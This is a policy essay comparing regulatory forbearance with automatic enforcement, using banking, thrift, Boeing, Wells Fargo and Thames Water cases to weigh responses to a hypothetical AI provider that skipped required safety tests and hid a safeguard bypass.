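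Microsoft did change, starting a security programme called the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the Board reported. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) says that by April 2025 the company had put in the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. The programme was still running when the company issued its *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026). *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, from the technology news site Thurrott, objected that Microsoft had not halted development of its main products, as it had for a security drive 22 years earlier, but described the company as sincere about doing better.

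Microsoft's defenders can fairly say that the company put a great deal of work into security and that federal offices kept their email. But engineer-months measure only effort, and the Board's recommendations set no date for deciding whether Microsoft had improved enough. Meanwhile, agencies were adopting more of its products, which would make it harder to switch providers later.

### Rivals with the same flaw

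OpenAI complained that California singled it out for a problem found at every major laboratory. The wider argument is that moving the hospitals to a rival with the same flaw would take three months and gain them nothing, and that attackers would use another model. After the June 2026 withdrawal, Adam Gleave of the research firm FAR.AI told Axios that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market".

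A regulator can check whether rivals share a flaw, and in Microsoft's case they did not. The Cyber Safety Review Board spoke to all the major US cloud companies and found that others had protections Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, kept a record, where it could, of the credentials it issued, so that its systems could recognise a forgery. Each of the technical safeguards the Board recommended was already in use by at least one large provider.

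AI models may share more weaknesses than login systems do, because developers train them in similar ways. Calder's regulator should try the bypass on rival models before telling anyone to switch, which should take far less time than moving a hospital. If every model fails, the hospitals have no safer model to switch to, so the argument for leniency is stronger even though the danger is more widespread. That argument would still excuse only the flaw and not any skipped tests, because the rivals may have run all of theirs.

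### Waiting for better evidence

First accounts of a failure are often wrong, and a regulator that waits can still act later. Microsoft initially assumed that the hackers had used ordinary methods such as stolen passwords, and took ten days to discover the forged credentials. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed Andersen's conviction in 2005 because the trial court had given the jury faulty instructions, but the firm had closed almost three years earlier. *Arthur Andersen and the capital punishment debate* concludes that ending the firm was justified anyway, but if it was not, the closure could not be undone.

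This argument is much stronger against closing a company than against withdrawing a model. Anthropic restored its two models within weeks of the June order. Delay can also do permanent damage if an attacker uses the flaw in the meantime.

Waiting is useful only if someone uses the time to collect evidence. Microsoft investigated for nine months but could not explain the theft because the logs did not exist. Calder's regulator can at least order the missing tests on the first day.

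### How closing one bank can empty another

A less obvious argument for leniency is that closing a bad bank can shut down a good one that has no dealings with it, as Morrison and White (2013) show theoretically in *Reputational Contagion and Optimal Regulatory Forbearance*.

In their model, depositors cannot tell sound banks from unsound ones, so they rely on the supervisor that licensed them. A good supervisor picks sound banks more often than not, while a bad one does no better than a coin toss. Nobody, including the supervisor, knows whether it is good or bad. Suppose, to use invented figures, that depositors think their supervisor is 60% likely to be good, and that a good supervisor licenses an unsound bank one time in five. The supervisor then audits its first bank and finds it unsound.

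If a supervisor closes a bank, depositors learn that it licensed a bad one. Out of 100 such supervisors, 12 of the 60 good ones and 20 of the 40 bad ones would have licensed a bad bank. The chance that this supervisor is good therefore falls from 60% to 12 in 32, or about 38%, assuming that both kinds are equally skilled at audits. Depositors may then refuse to trust the next bank it licenses, even if that bank would probably be worth having. They give up too soon because they don't count the benefits of banking that go to other people, such as the bankers.

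The supervisor has to compare two losses. Let *L* be what it recovers by closing the bad bank and *B* the smaller amount it can expect from leaving it open. Let *W* be the expected value of the next bank and *r* what the same money would earn if depositors kept it out of banks. When silence would keep the next bank open, forbearance is better if

*L* − *B* < *W* − *r*

Suppose closing a bad bank recovers 82, while leaving it open yields 80, and the next bank would produce 104 instead of 100 if depositors are not frightened. The supervisor should then say nothing, because silence loses 2 and saves 4. If the supervisor had a weaker reputation, silence would be a gamble, because the bad bank might fail anyway and frighten depositors as much as closure would.

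The result depends on secrecy. Morrison and White point out that Northern Rock, a British bank, suffered a run in 2007 after the Bank of England announced its support, while two larger banks that received secret loans did not. The result also depends on the supervisor having a middling reputation, because a highly trusted supervisor can safely admit a mistake, while there is no banking system worth protecting under a thoroughly distrusted one. Finally, the supervisor in the model cares only about public welfare, unlike the officials in Kane and Yu's account, who were protecting their careers.

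The argument applies to AI only if hospitals choose models because a regulator has approved them, and if an order against Calder would lead hospitals to abandon sound models too. That is unlikely unless the law requires approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would.

Secrecy would be a problem even then. Word of Calder's flaw is already spreading, and another company told officials about the bypass in June. Secrecy would also leave the hospitals unable to protect themselves, and the Cyber Safety Review Board made the same complaint about Microsoft's uncorrected statement.

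### Surprises and predictable failures

In a second model, the answer depends on how likely the trouble seemed beforehand. *Forbearance and prompt corrective action* (Kocherlakota and Shim, 2005) gives the example of someone who borrows to open a restaurant and pledges a house as collateral. The bank cannot easily seize the borrower's future earnings, so the borrower repays to avoid losing the house. If house prices then collapse, the restaurant is as good a business as before, but its owner could default and lose only a house that is now worth much less.

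The bank's depositors want to close the restaurant and take the proceeds, which would destroy a business worth keeping. Taxpayers can prevent this by guaranteeing the deposits in return for premiums when house prices hold up, but they will do so only if they expect to break even.

Suppose a collapse would cost taxpayers 60, and the most they can collect otherwise is 10 (again, invented figures). If the chance of a collapse is 10%, they expect to pay 6 and receive 9. The guarantee is affordable, so the regulator should leave the restaurant open even once it is certain that taxpayers will lose money this time. If the chance is 20%, they expect to pay 12 and receive 8. The regulator then has to liquidate some businesses to reduce the bill and, if a collapse is likely enough, should start as soon as prices fall. Whether the regulator should forbear or act promptly therefore depends on how likely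 the collapse was beforehand. Kocherlakota and Shim suggest that Japan's regulators may have been right to spare weak banks after property prices fell in the early 1990s, a decision critics blamed them for.

The model leaves out moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others are expected to bear the loss. Its shock comes from the property market, and nothing the banker does makes the shock more likely. Kocherlakota and Shim contrast this with Shim's earlier model, in which returns depend partly on the banker's effort, which the regulator can't observe. In that model, the best policy is always to act promptly, although this sometimes means rescuing the bank instead of closing it.

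The case for leniency would apply to an AI flaw that came from outside, surprised everyone and left the service worth running. A new kind of attack that defeated every developer's safeguards might qualify. The case also requires that someone had been collecting premiums to pay for the damage, and nobody has done that for Calder's customers. Calder chose not to run the missing tests, so Shim's earlier model covers that part of its breach.

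### When leniency is defensible

The KPMG agreement set specific requirements for the firm, a monitor to check that it met them, and a date by which prosecutors had to drop the charge, pursue it or extend the deferral. The damage was also mostly financial, so the government could measure it and recover part of it. Microsoft faced no such deadline, and nobody could be sure that its fixes were complete because nobody knew how the key had been stolen.

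Leniency towards an AI provider is defensible under similar conditions. The provider must be able to fix the breach, and an outsider must be able to check whether it has. The possible harm in the meantime must be limited, so that the regulator knows roughly the worst outcome it is accepting on other people's behalf. The reprieve must also have a fixed end date, with the sanction ready to take effect if the provider has not fixed the breach by then.

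Calder could meet two of these conditions. It can finish its tests and try to block the bypass, and the regulator can give it three weeks and sign a withdrawal order that takes effect on the twenty-second day unless independent testers are satisfied. Showing that the harm is bounded is harder, because that depends on the missing tests. The regulator could use its five days to run the most worrying tests itself. If the results are bad, or if it cannot get any, the regulator has no basis for leaving the model as it is for another three weeks, however many hospitals rely on it.

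## The case for automatic enforcement

The officials who kept insolvent American thrifts open in the 1980s also meant their leniency to be temporary. They expected interest rates to fall and the thrifts to recover. Rates fell, but most of the troubled thrifts did not recover, and taxpayers paid most of the cost. People who want the law to dictate a regulator's response usually start their argument with this record, because those officials had the power to act earlier and chose to wait.

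### How insolvent thrifts stayed open

Thrifts took deposits that customers could withdraw at short notice and lent the money as mortgages, mostly at fixed rates. When interest rates reached record highs in the early 1980s, thrifts had to pay depositors more than their old mortgages earned. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking*, a history by the FDIC, which insures American bank deposits, counts 415 insolvent thrifts at the end of 1982.

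The Federal Home Loan Bank Board regulated thrifts and ran the fund that insured their deposits. A national commission later estimated that closing the 415 thrifts in early 1983 would have cost about $25 billion, but the fund held only $6.3 billion. The Reagan administration adamantly opposed spending public money on the thrifts, and many officials believed the losses existed only on paper. The Board therefore changed its rules so that fewer thrifts would count as failing.

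The Federal Home Loan Bank Board cut the capital a thrift needed from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980 and 3% in January 1982. New thrifts had 20 years to reach that level, so an owner could put in $2 million and hold $1.3 billion of assets by the end of the first year. The Board also let thrifts spread some losses over ten years and count the unrecognised part as an asset.

The Board's most generous change concerned takeovers. Suppose a thrift takes over an insolvent one that owes depositors $100,000 and whose only asset is a $100,000 mortgage, now worth $80,000 because it pays a low rate. The buyer records the missing $20,000 as an asset called goodwill, which it can write off over 40 years, at $500 a year. But it also expects the borrower to repay the full $100,000, and it books that $20,000 gain as income over about ten years, at $2,000 a year. Taking on a $20,000 shortfall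 therefore adds $1,500 a year to the buyer's reported profit for ten years. By the end of 1983, goodwill made up 67% of the capital that thrifts reported under the Board's rules.

These changes later hindered the Board's own enforcement. Its powers depended on reported capital, so it had to wait until a thrift was insolvent even under the lenient rules. The FDIC history says the Board also generally had only five enforcement lawyers until 1984, and that they pursued only the strongest cases and compromised on the terms of their orders.

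### Why the owners gambled

Suppose a thrift owes its depositors 95 and has assets worth 93. A safe investment that earns 1 would leave it 1 short, and the owners would get nothing. A speculative loan with an even chance of gaining 10 or losing 12 loses 1 on average. But if it pays off, the owners have 8, and if it fails, they still get nothing. The insurance fund would pay 1 after the safe investment and an average of 7 after the gamble.

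Depositors had little reason to object, because in 1980 Congress had raised the insured amount from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. Congress also let thrifts make riskier loans, including loans to property developers for the full appraised value of a project. If a developer wanted $1 million for two years, the thrift might lend $1.28 million, pay itself the extra $280,000 as interest and fees, and report a profit before the developer had repaid anything. A thrift that grew quickly could use the fees from new loans to hide defaults on old ones.

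Thrifts' total assets grew by 56% between the end of 1982 and the end of 1985, more than twice the growth at banks. Empire Savings and Loan, near Dallas, grew from about $13 million to more than $300 million in two years and failed in March 1984. According to *The Cost of Buying Time* (Thomson, 1993), fraud accounted for only about 10% of the cost of closing insolvent thrifts, though it received most of the press coverage.

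Edward Kane blames the terms of the bet. Kane and Yu argue that by leaving an insolvent thrift open, the insurance fund in effect supplied the capital the owners had lost, but without the shares or dividends any private investor would have demanded, so it gained little when a thrift recovered. Thomson adds that the bet on interest rates was also lopsided, because homeowners refinance when rates fall, so thrifts gained less from a fall than they lost from a rise.

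Benston and Carhill disagree. Their 1992 study, which Kane and Yu discuss, found that many troubled thrifts did not take excessive risks and that forbearance between 1985 and 1989 turned out well for taxpayers. Kane and Yu used data from the same source and reached the opposite conclusion after charging the thrifts for the capital that the deposit insurance fund had supplied.

### What the delay cost

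The best-known estimate of the cost of delay comes from a 1991 memo by the Congressional Budget Office. *Budget Office took pains in estimating bailout*, a letter to the editor in American Banker defending the memo, explains the method. The Office examined 1,130 thrifts that the government had closed or sold since 1980, or expected to deal with in 1991. They had been insolvent for an average of 38 months before the government acted, and the total cost was $127 billion in 1990 dollars. The Office used a statistical model to estimate the cost of acting as soon as each thrift became insolvent, including losses that the thrifts had not yet recorded. It estimated that cost at $61 billion, which means delay added about $66 billion and roughly doubled the total.

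Kane and Yu point out that this estimate is biased, because a study of failed thrifts leaves out those that used the extra time to recover and so saved the fund money. But according to the letter, the Office had checked this and found that allowing for the survivors lowered its estimate by only $1.5 billion. About 345 thrifts that had been insolvent at some point in the 1980s were solvent again in 1991, but the Office expected 70% of them to fail eventually.

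A study by Thomson and Ramon DeGennaro avoids the bias by starting from the thrifts that received forbearance. It follows 952 thrifts that fell short of capital standards at the end of 1979. By July 1992, 362 of them had closed. Even after discounting for the passage of time, those closures cost more than twice as much as dealing with all 952 in 1980 would have.

Closing the insolvent thrifts in 1983 would have cost $25 billion, and the crisis eventually cost roughly $160 billion. The difference between these figures overstates the effect of delay, because the later one includes losses from thrifts that were still solvent in 1983 or did not yet exist.

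Waiting may still have been reasonable at first. *Thrift Industry* (1987), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, followed 222 thrifts that were insolvent under ordinary accounting in December 1982. By September 1986, 65 had become solvent again, 77 had closed or merged, and 80 were still open and insolvent. The auditors thought waiting had been reasonable in 1982, when the problem was high interest rates, which tend to come down. By 1986 the problem was bad loans, which were at least as likely to get worse as to get better. The Board was still waiting, by then partly because its fund could not afford to do anything else.

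Kane and Yu calculate that between 1985 and 1988, regulatory delays of a year or less would have saved money as often as they lost it, not counting the wider harm. The large losses came from renewing the delays year after year.

The wider economy suffered too. Hundtofte (2017), in *Does Going Easy on Distressed Banks Help the Macroeconomy*, compared states by the share of their banking business in institutions that regulators left open with less than 3% capital. Regulators might have been lenient where they already expected trouble, so he relied on two differences between states that had little to do with their prospects in the 1980s. One was whether the state had long ago created a charter for savings banks, which the better-funded FDIC insured. The other was how lenient thrift regulators were in the rest of the state's supervisory district. States with more forbearance had a property boom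 while it lasted and a deeper slump afterwards, with cumulative declines in real GDP averaging more than 3%.

The savings banks are also the best evidence against limiting a regulator's discretion. High interest rates hit them as hard as other thrifts, and the FDIC gave some of them time to recover. But it had the money to close the worst ones and restricted growth at the others, and their failures cost far less. Discretion worked tolerably well for an agency with more than 3,500 employees, while the thrift fund had 34, by Hundtofte's count. The EU's AI Office, which has a small unit for the riskiest models, is closer to the thrift fund.

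### Loans to failing firms in Japan

Japanese banks were lenient with their borrowers, and the government let them. Share and property prices collapsed in the early 1990s, leaving many companies unable to repay their loans. A bank that admitted a borrower could not repay had to record a loss, which reduced its capital. If the bank instead lent the borrower enough to pay the interest, a practice economists call evergreening, the old loan still looked sound.

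In *Unnatural Selection* (2003; journal version 2005), Peek and Rosengren tested whether banks were doing this. They had records of each bank's lending to each company listed on the Tokyo Stock Exchange between 1993 and 1999. For each pair of bank and company, they estimated the chance that the bank had increased its lending over the year, given the company's earlier profits and share price, the bank's own health and any corporate ties between the two. They looked only at increases because a loan can shrink through routine repayment, while a bank has to decide to lend more.

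Companies in poor condition were far more likely than healthy ones to get new loans, the opposite of what ordinary caution would produce. The pattern was stronger at banks whose capital was close to the legal minimum, which had the most to lose by admitting a bad loan. It was much weaker among non-bank lenders.

Share prices suggest that the banks were not simply lending more to companies they could tell were about to recover. Peek and Rosengren found that, between 1996 and 1998, the share price of a company whose total loans had increased did about 2.4% worse over the following year, after allowing for its industry and the general market. When the extra money came from the company's main bank, which should have known it best, the shortfall was more than 3%.

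Officials helped by denying the problem. Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap (2006) studied how the loans affected other companies in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan*. According to the published version of their paper, a vice minister reportedly said in February 1999 that the banking problems "would be over within a matter of weeks". In 2002 the regulator was still claiming that banks had enough capital.

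These results weaken Kocherlakota and Shim's suggestion that Japan may have been right to spare its banks. Their argument holds only if businesses are still worth running after the shock, but much of the new lending went to companies that continued to do badly. A short reprieve in the early 1990s may still have been sensible, and the mistake may have been letting it last a decade.

### The harm to healthy competitors

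Caballero and colleagues identified zombie firms by their interest payments, so that they could test whether zombies were unproductive without assuming it in the definition. For each listed company they calculated the least interest it could have paid on its debts at the best market rates. If it had paid less than that, they inferred that a lender was subsidising it. By this measure the share of zombies rose from between 5% and 15% before 1993 to more than a quarter from the mid-1990s.

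They then found that industries with more zombies created and destroyed fewer jobs and were less productive. As the number of zombies rose, healthy companies in those industries invested less and hired fewer people. The zombies kept customers and workers that would otherwise have gone to better firms, which made it less profitable to enter the market or expand.

Insolvent American thrifts did similar damage. Those in Texas offered high interest rates to attract deposits, so sound banks and thrifts there had to pay about half a percentage point more than those elsewhere. The gap had almost disappeared by the end of 1989, after regulators began closing or merging the worst offenders.

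According to the FDIC history, sound banks that were losing borrowers to careless thrifts also began to relax their own standards. Hugh McColl, who ran the large bank NCNB, said that even a bank with the wisest lending policy could be ruined if a careless neighbour financed too many buildings.

Something similar could happen in AI. Suppose a rival of Calder's ran all the required tests, which took six weeks and cost $3 million. Calder skipped half of them, released its model first and signed up the hospitals. Hospitals need three months to switch, so they are unlikely to move when the rival's model arrives. If the regulator then doesn't penalize the breach, Calder keeps the savings and the customers. The rival's managers may test less next time, just as the banks lowered their lending standards.

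The evidence for this comes from banks and their borrowers, whose situation differs from Calder's in one respect. Zombie firms undercut their competitors because someone else was covering their losses, whereas Calder is profitable and its advantage is the time and money it saved by not testing. A fine larger than that saving would remove part of the advantage but would not bring back the customers a safer rival had lost, so leniency harms that rival most if it also lets Calder keep growing.

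### What Congress required in 1991

Thrift regulators had a capital threshold, but they were not required to act when a thrift fell below it. In February 1987 the Bank Board kept its 3% capital requirement but announced that, for thrifts that met certain conditions, it was "unlikely to take administrative action to enforce the minimum capital requirements", according to GAO.

Congress responded in December 1991 with prompt corrective action, part of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation Improvement Act. It sorts banks into five categories by capital and requires supervisors to act as a bank falls to a lower one. The table gives the main thresholds that regulators set when the system took effect in December 1992. Most are percentages of risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. Banks also have to pass other capital tests.

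| Category | Capital | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 10% or more | No special restrictions |
| Adequately capitalised | 8% to 10% | The bank needs a waiver to take deposits through brokers |
| Undercapitalised | Below 8% | It must submit a plan to restore its capital, normally within 45 days. It may not pay dividends, and it needs approval to open branches or buy other firms. Supervisors limit its growth. |
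| Significantly undercapitalised | Below 6% | Supervisors must also take at least one stronger step, such as making it sell shares, merge or replace its managers. Senior executives need approval for bonuses and pay rises. |
| Critically undercapitalised | Tangible equity of 2% or less of total assets | Supervisors must put it in the hands of a receiver or conservator within 90 days, or justify another course |

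The last threshold is above zero so that the authorities can act before the bank's debts exceed its assets. If a bank with assets of 100 owes 98, the authorities can lose 2 when they sell the assets and still pay everyone. If they wait until it owes 103, someone else has to cover the difference. Kane and Yu describe the aim as making regulators act like a careful private insurer, which would require the owners to put in more money or give up the bank.

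Supervisors can still forbear under the 90-day rule, but not indefinitely. A supervisor can choose an alternative to appointing a receiver or conservator if it documents why that would work better and the FDIC agrees. It must review the decision every 90 days. If the bank is still critically undercapitalised after roughly a year, the supervisor must appoint a receiver unless the bank meets several conditions, including positive net worth and improving finances, and the heads of both agencies certify that it is viable.

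### What capital did not show

The system has had a mixed record. In 2011 the GAO found that during the financial crisis, every bank that entered the process because of low capital and then failed caused a loss to the insurance fund. As a share of assets, these losses were similar to those at failed banks that had never entered the process. Supervisors often followed the rules, but a bank's loans had usually been going bad for a while by the time its reported capital fell below the threshold.

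The thrift crisis showed how much a finding of insolvency can depend on what a regulator measures. In 1986, the number of thrifts counted as insolvent varied more than fivefold with the accounting method.

| How insolvency was measured | Insolvent thrifts in 1986 |
|---|---|
| The Bank Board's own accounting rules | 225 |
| Ordinary accounting rules | 445 |
| Ordinary rules, leaving out goodwill and other intangible assets | 672 |
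| Kane and Yu's estimate of market value | 1,194 |

A law that ordered the Board to close every insolvent thrift, but let the Board decide how to measure insolvency, would have missed about four in five of the insolvent thrifts in the last row.

Silicon Valley Bank repeated part of this history. It had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds with low fixed rates, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. By the end of that year it had about $16 billion of equity and about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it planned to hold until they matured. Accounting rules let it leave those losses out of its reported capital, so it still counted as well capitalised and prompt corrective action did not apply. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed to raise money. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and regulators closed the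 bank on 10 March.

But its supervisors had noticed problems that the capital ratio did not show. According to the Federal Reserve's own review in April 2023, the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks, and supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix them quickly. The failure is therefore evidence against both the automatic rule, which relied on a figure that looked healthy until the end, and discretion, which officials were too slow to use. A rule that required a stronger measure whenever a finding stayed open past its deadline might have forced supervisors to act months earlier, even if capital looked fine.

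### An illustrative ladder for AI providers

AI currently has no single figure that works even as well as capital does for banks. But an inspector can verify many breaches of safety obligations from a date or a document, such as the date a late report arrived or a letter refusing access. A legislature could make these breaches trigger enforcement automatically. The ladder below is an illustration, and its time limits are invented.

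| Step | Trigger | Measure the regulator must take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An incident report or a required test result is seven days late | Publish a notice and require a dated repair plan within 14 days |
| 2 | The provider refuses an evaluation, or releases a version without finishing the required tests | Stop it from taking new customers, and have independent testers do the missing work at its expense |
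| 3 | The provider misses a repair deadline, or has hidden a flaw it knew about | Switch off the affected functions where possible, install an outside monitor, and tell essential users to rehearse their fallbacks |
| 4 | The breach continues 90 days after the provider reached step 3 | Begin to withdraw the model in stages, unless a second authority agrees to a 30-day delay and both publish their reasons |

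Calder would go straight to step 3 because it released its model with half the tests missing, which is enough for step 2, and its staff hid the bypass. The regulator would not have to debate whether to stop new sales or order the missing tests, and Calder would have nothing to gain by lobbying against either measure. A ladder like this would also set the deadlines that the EU's AI Act lacks.

A provider that hides a flaw is placed two steps higher on the ladder than one that reports it late. If the ladder treated them alike, a company that had missed its reporting deadline would have no reason to report the flaw at all. The difference encourages late reporting only if hidden flaws have a fair chance of being discovered, which is one reason refusing an evaluation warrants step 2.

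Companies would look for ways around the triggers. A provider could submit an empty report on time, so the law would have to specify what a report must contain. It could promise repairs by a date three years away, so the regulator would have to set the final deadline. The regulator could also cheat, as the Bank Board did, by redefining a missed deadline as a revised schedule. That would be harder if a second body had to certify when a trigger had been met.

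More seriously, these triggers measure the provider's conduct rather than the danger its model poses. A provider could submit every report on time and still run a model that helps people attack hospitals, much as Silicon Valley Bank passed its capital tests before it failed. Another provider could reach step 2 for not running tests that its model would have passed. The ladder therefore can't replace an emergency power based on judgment. Calder's regulator has five days, so waiting 90 days for step 4 may be far too slow. The ladder sets a minimum response, and the regulator would still have to decide whether the evidence called for more.

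### Escalation without forced closure

The usual objection to automatic enforcement is that a fixed rule applies even when it would do more harm than good. A law that ordered Calder's model off the market five days after any serious breach would stop benefit payments whether the flaw was trivial or grave. Supporters of leniency can add that some breaches are resolved without enforcement. Besides the insolvent thrifts, GAO tracked 916 that were barely solvent in 1982. By 1986, 280 of them had built up strong capital, while only 186 had become insolvent. Closing all 916 at once would have destroyed many sound businesses.

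This is a good argument against automatic closure, but a rule can require a regulator to escalate without requiring it to close anything. Under prompt corrective action, a barely solvent bank has to stop paying dividends, limit its growth and produce a plan. The bank can still recover, and it does less damage in the meantime if it is going to fail. The first three steps of the illustrative ladder don't disconnect a whole hospital service, although switching off a function could interrupt part of one. The fourth step begins a staged withdrawal, which is tolerable only if someone has arranged for essential users to keep a service while they move.

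Even a strict system needs an exception for unforeseen cases, and the law on failing banks has one. The FDIC must normally resolve a failed bank by the method that costs its insurance fund least. It can depart from this rule because of a risk to the wider financial system, but only with the approval of two-thirds of its own board, two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's board, and the Treasury Secretary, who must consult the President. They used this exception on 12 March 2023 to protect all of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, including those with accounts far above the insured limit. Officials did set the automatic rule aside when enough people depended on the bank, but they had to make a recorded decision in their own names, whereas the Bank Board could be lenient simply by not acting.

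Such an exception also weakens the rule, because if every provider that serves hospitals can expect one, the rule binds only providers that few people would miss. This is another form of the time-inconsistency problem, and moving the decision to more senior officials does not remove it. Moving the decision does make it harder to grant leniency quietly, and it gives a safer competitor a decision to challenge.

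A rule also cannot make up for missing money. If prompt corrective action had existed in 1983, it would have required the thrift fund to close institutions at a cost of about $25 billion when the fund had $6.3 billion. Congress would have had to pay or suspend the law, and the Board might have found another way to make the thrifts look solvent. An AI regulator would face the same temptation at step 4 if nobody had set aside money to keep the hospitals' service running during the withdrawal. It could accept a doubtful repair as complete, and the ladder would then trigger no further steps.

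## The case for continued operation under restrictions

Steps 2 and 3 of the illustrative ladder would leave most of Calder's service running, stop the company from taking new customers and put an outside monitor in its offices. A regulator could keep such measures in place until Calder had met stated conditions, however long the repairs took. American authorities have treated a large bank and an aircraft manufacturer this way.

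A growth cap puts most of the cost on Calder's owners, because the company loses the business it would have won while the hospitals keep the service they have. The cap also stops the regulator's position from getting worse, as the US government's did when its agencies adopted more of Microsoft's products. If Calder can't take new customers, no more hospitals come to depend on it during the repairs, and a rival that ran all its tests can compete for them.

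The cap costs little at first and more each month. Suppose Calder's revenue had been growing by 5% a month. Without the cap, revenue would be 5% higher after one month and 80% higher after a year. A company growing by 5% a year would need 12 years to fall as far behind. A single fine costs the same however long the repairs take, so a cap gives a fast-growing company a stronger reason to finish them quickly.

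### Wells Fargo's seven years under a cap

In February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, ordered Wells Fargo to stop growing after staff had opened accounts without customers' permission, among other abuses. Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reports that the order limited the bank to its size at the end of 2017, which was $1.95 trillion in total assets. National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo sheds asset cap, ending seven years of handcuffs* describes the measure as novel at the time. The bank could still lend and take deposits, but once it reached the limit it had to give up one asset to add another. It also had to replace three board members, according to *Fed lifts growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025) by ICBA, a trade association of small banks.

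The Federal Reserve (2025) removed the cap on 3 June 2025, after the bank had improved its governance and risk management and an outside reviewer had examined the work. The rest of the order stayed in force until 5 March 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) announced that the bank had by then completed two outside reviews and shown that the improvements were effective.

Wells Fargo stayed open throughout and met the conditions, which is the outcome supporters of this approach want. But the cap lasted more than seven years, and outsiders can't easily judge why it ended when it did. National Mortgage News says progress seemed slow until January 2025, after which regulators ended seven enforcement actions against the bank in five months. A new administration took office that month, so the supervisors may have changed as well as the bank. The outside reviews are some evidence that the bank did change.

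The cap also did little to protect existing customers. In a June 2025 letter, House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed further cases against the bank, including a $35 million SEC fine for failing to act in the best interest of investment clients. Some of the conduct may have predated the cap, since penalties often come years later.

### Boeing's production limit

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737 Max in flight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) found weaknesses in Boeing's controls and limited production to 38 of the jets a month. The agency had never set a formal limit before, according to FTN News' *Boeing raises 737 Max output to 47 aircraft a month*. The table combines that account with reports by Yamat and Funk (2025) for the Associated Press and by the trade site AviationPros.

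| Date | Jets a month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 38 | The FAA imposes the limit after the accident |
| October 2025 | 42 | FAA inspectors review the production lines |
| May 2026 | 47 | Boeing tests its system at this rate, and the FAA reviews the lines again |
| Not yet agreed | 52, later 63 | Boeing's next targets, if regulators consent |

Accounts differ on whether a formal cap still exists. AirInsight's *737 MAX* says the FAA dropped the numerical limit in March 2026 and began supervising Boeing based on its performance, but AviationPros described the May production increase as the second since the agency imposed the cap. Either way, FAA inspectors reviewed the production lines before Boeing increased output.

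Boeing had a strong reason to satisfy the FAA. Aircraft makers can't collect full payment until they deliver, as American Machinist's *FAA Approves 737 MAX Rate Increase* explains, so every month under the production limit delayed income from Boeing's long order backlog. The FAA also raised the limit in small steps, while the Federal Reserve lifted Wells Fargo's asset cap all at once. This lets inspectors check whether quality holds at 42 jets a month before they allow 47.

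The FAA's limit on Boeing's production suited the danger better than Wells Fargo's limit did, because a factory that rushes may build more faulty jets. But it could not protect passengers on jets that Boeing had already delivered. The FAA took the much blunter step of grounding delivered jets with the same kind of door plug until airlines had inspected them.

### Thames Water and the fines it wanted lifted

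Thames Water, which has 16 million customers, shows what can happen when a regulator monitors a failing company but has little power to direct it. The environment secretary told Parliament in June that the company had underperformed for 15 years and had unacceptable levels of serious pollution (Reynolds (2026), in *2026 Statement on Thames Water*). Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales, put the company under a "Turnaround Oversight Regime" in 2024, after its shareholders withdrew their support. The regime let Ofwat monitor the company more closely and challenge its plans, but it did not change how the company is governed, according to *Reject Thames Water investors* (2026), by MPs on the EFRA Committee. A local MP reported that the company received another one-star environmental rating in November 2026 (Dillon (2026), in *Thames Water*).

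The company's creditors, known together as London & Valley Water, offered to rescue it and asked for relief from fines as part of the deal. The argument for relief is that fines use up money the company needs for pipes and treatment works, so it fails again and incurs more fines. The EFRA Committee accepts that this "doom loop" exists and expects penalties of more than £900 million over five years. The committee still rejected forbearance because the public would see it as rewarding failure. Reynolds had objected to other parts of the creditors' plan, including lower performance standards and delays to environmental work.

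The company also spends more on interest than it would on fines. The expected penalties of £900 million over five years come to about £180 million a year. In a July debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Future of Thames Water*, an MP said the company had paid £338 million in interest in six months of 2025. At that rate, interest costs nearly four times as much as the penalties would, so forgiving the fines would leave most of the company's financial problem in place.

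The creditors then changed their offer. Under the plan that Thames Water recommended to Ofwat on 1 December, the company would pay all its outstanding fines without recovering the money from customers, as Wraight reports in *Thames Water board recommends L&VW recapitalisation to Ofwat* (2026). The creditors would write off about £7.4 billion of debt and put in £3.5 billion of equity. The company would pay no dividends until it either returned to the stock market or left the oversight regime, which it expects no earlier than April 2035. The government would receive a "golden share" that let it enforce the new owners' promises, according to Reuters' *Thames Water’s creditors offer $4.58 billion in equity in rescue bid* (2026). The plan also includes a £1.47 billion reserve for possible performance fines, according to EconoTimes' *Lenders Propose £10 Billion Package to Avert Thames Water Nationalization*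 (2026).

The creditors now offer to pay the fines the company already owed, so it apparently could be rescued without having them forgiven. But the creditors still want other concessions. Wraight reports that their plan depends on changes to the terms Ofwat set for 2025 to 2030. Ofwat was still reviewing the plan on 3 December.

Ofwat handled a smaller company's penalty differently, accepting a legally binding £30.5 million package from South East Water in July 2026 in place of a proposed £22.5 million fine, according to South East Water's *Ofwat undertakings*. The package includes £13 million of investment following an independent review of the company's resilience. An AI regulator could likewise make Calder spend its fine on testing and repairs. It would have to check that Calder had not already planned that spending, because otherwise the penalty would cost the company nothing.

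### What to cap at an AI company

A bank's total assets are a single figure that accountants already calculate, but an AI company can grow in several ways, and a limit on one does not restrict the others.

| What the regulator limits | What this is meant to prevent | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New customers | More people coming to depend on the provider | Existing customers send more work or resell their access |
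| New uses in critical sectors | Deeper dependence in hospitals, banks and public offices | A customer finds a new use for the model and tells nobody |
| Computing power | Growth in total use, or the training of larger models | More efficient software does more with the same chips, or a busy week leaves hospitals short |
| More capable releases | New dangers reaching the public | The company uses an unreleased model itself or calls a large change a minor update |

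The regulator would probably combine the first two limits for Calder and cap existing customers' total use, with some allowance for a hospital's busy weeks. A limit on computing power should apply only to training, so that obeying the order never stops Calder from sorting scans.

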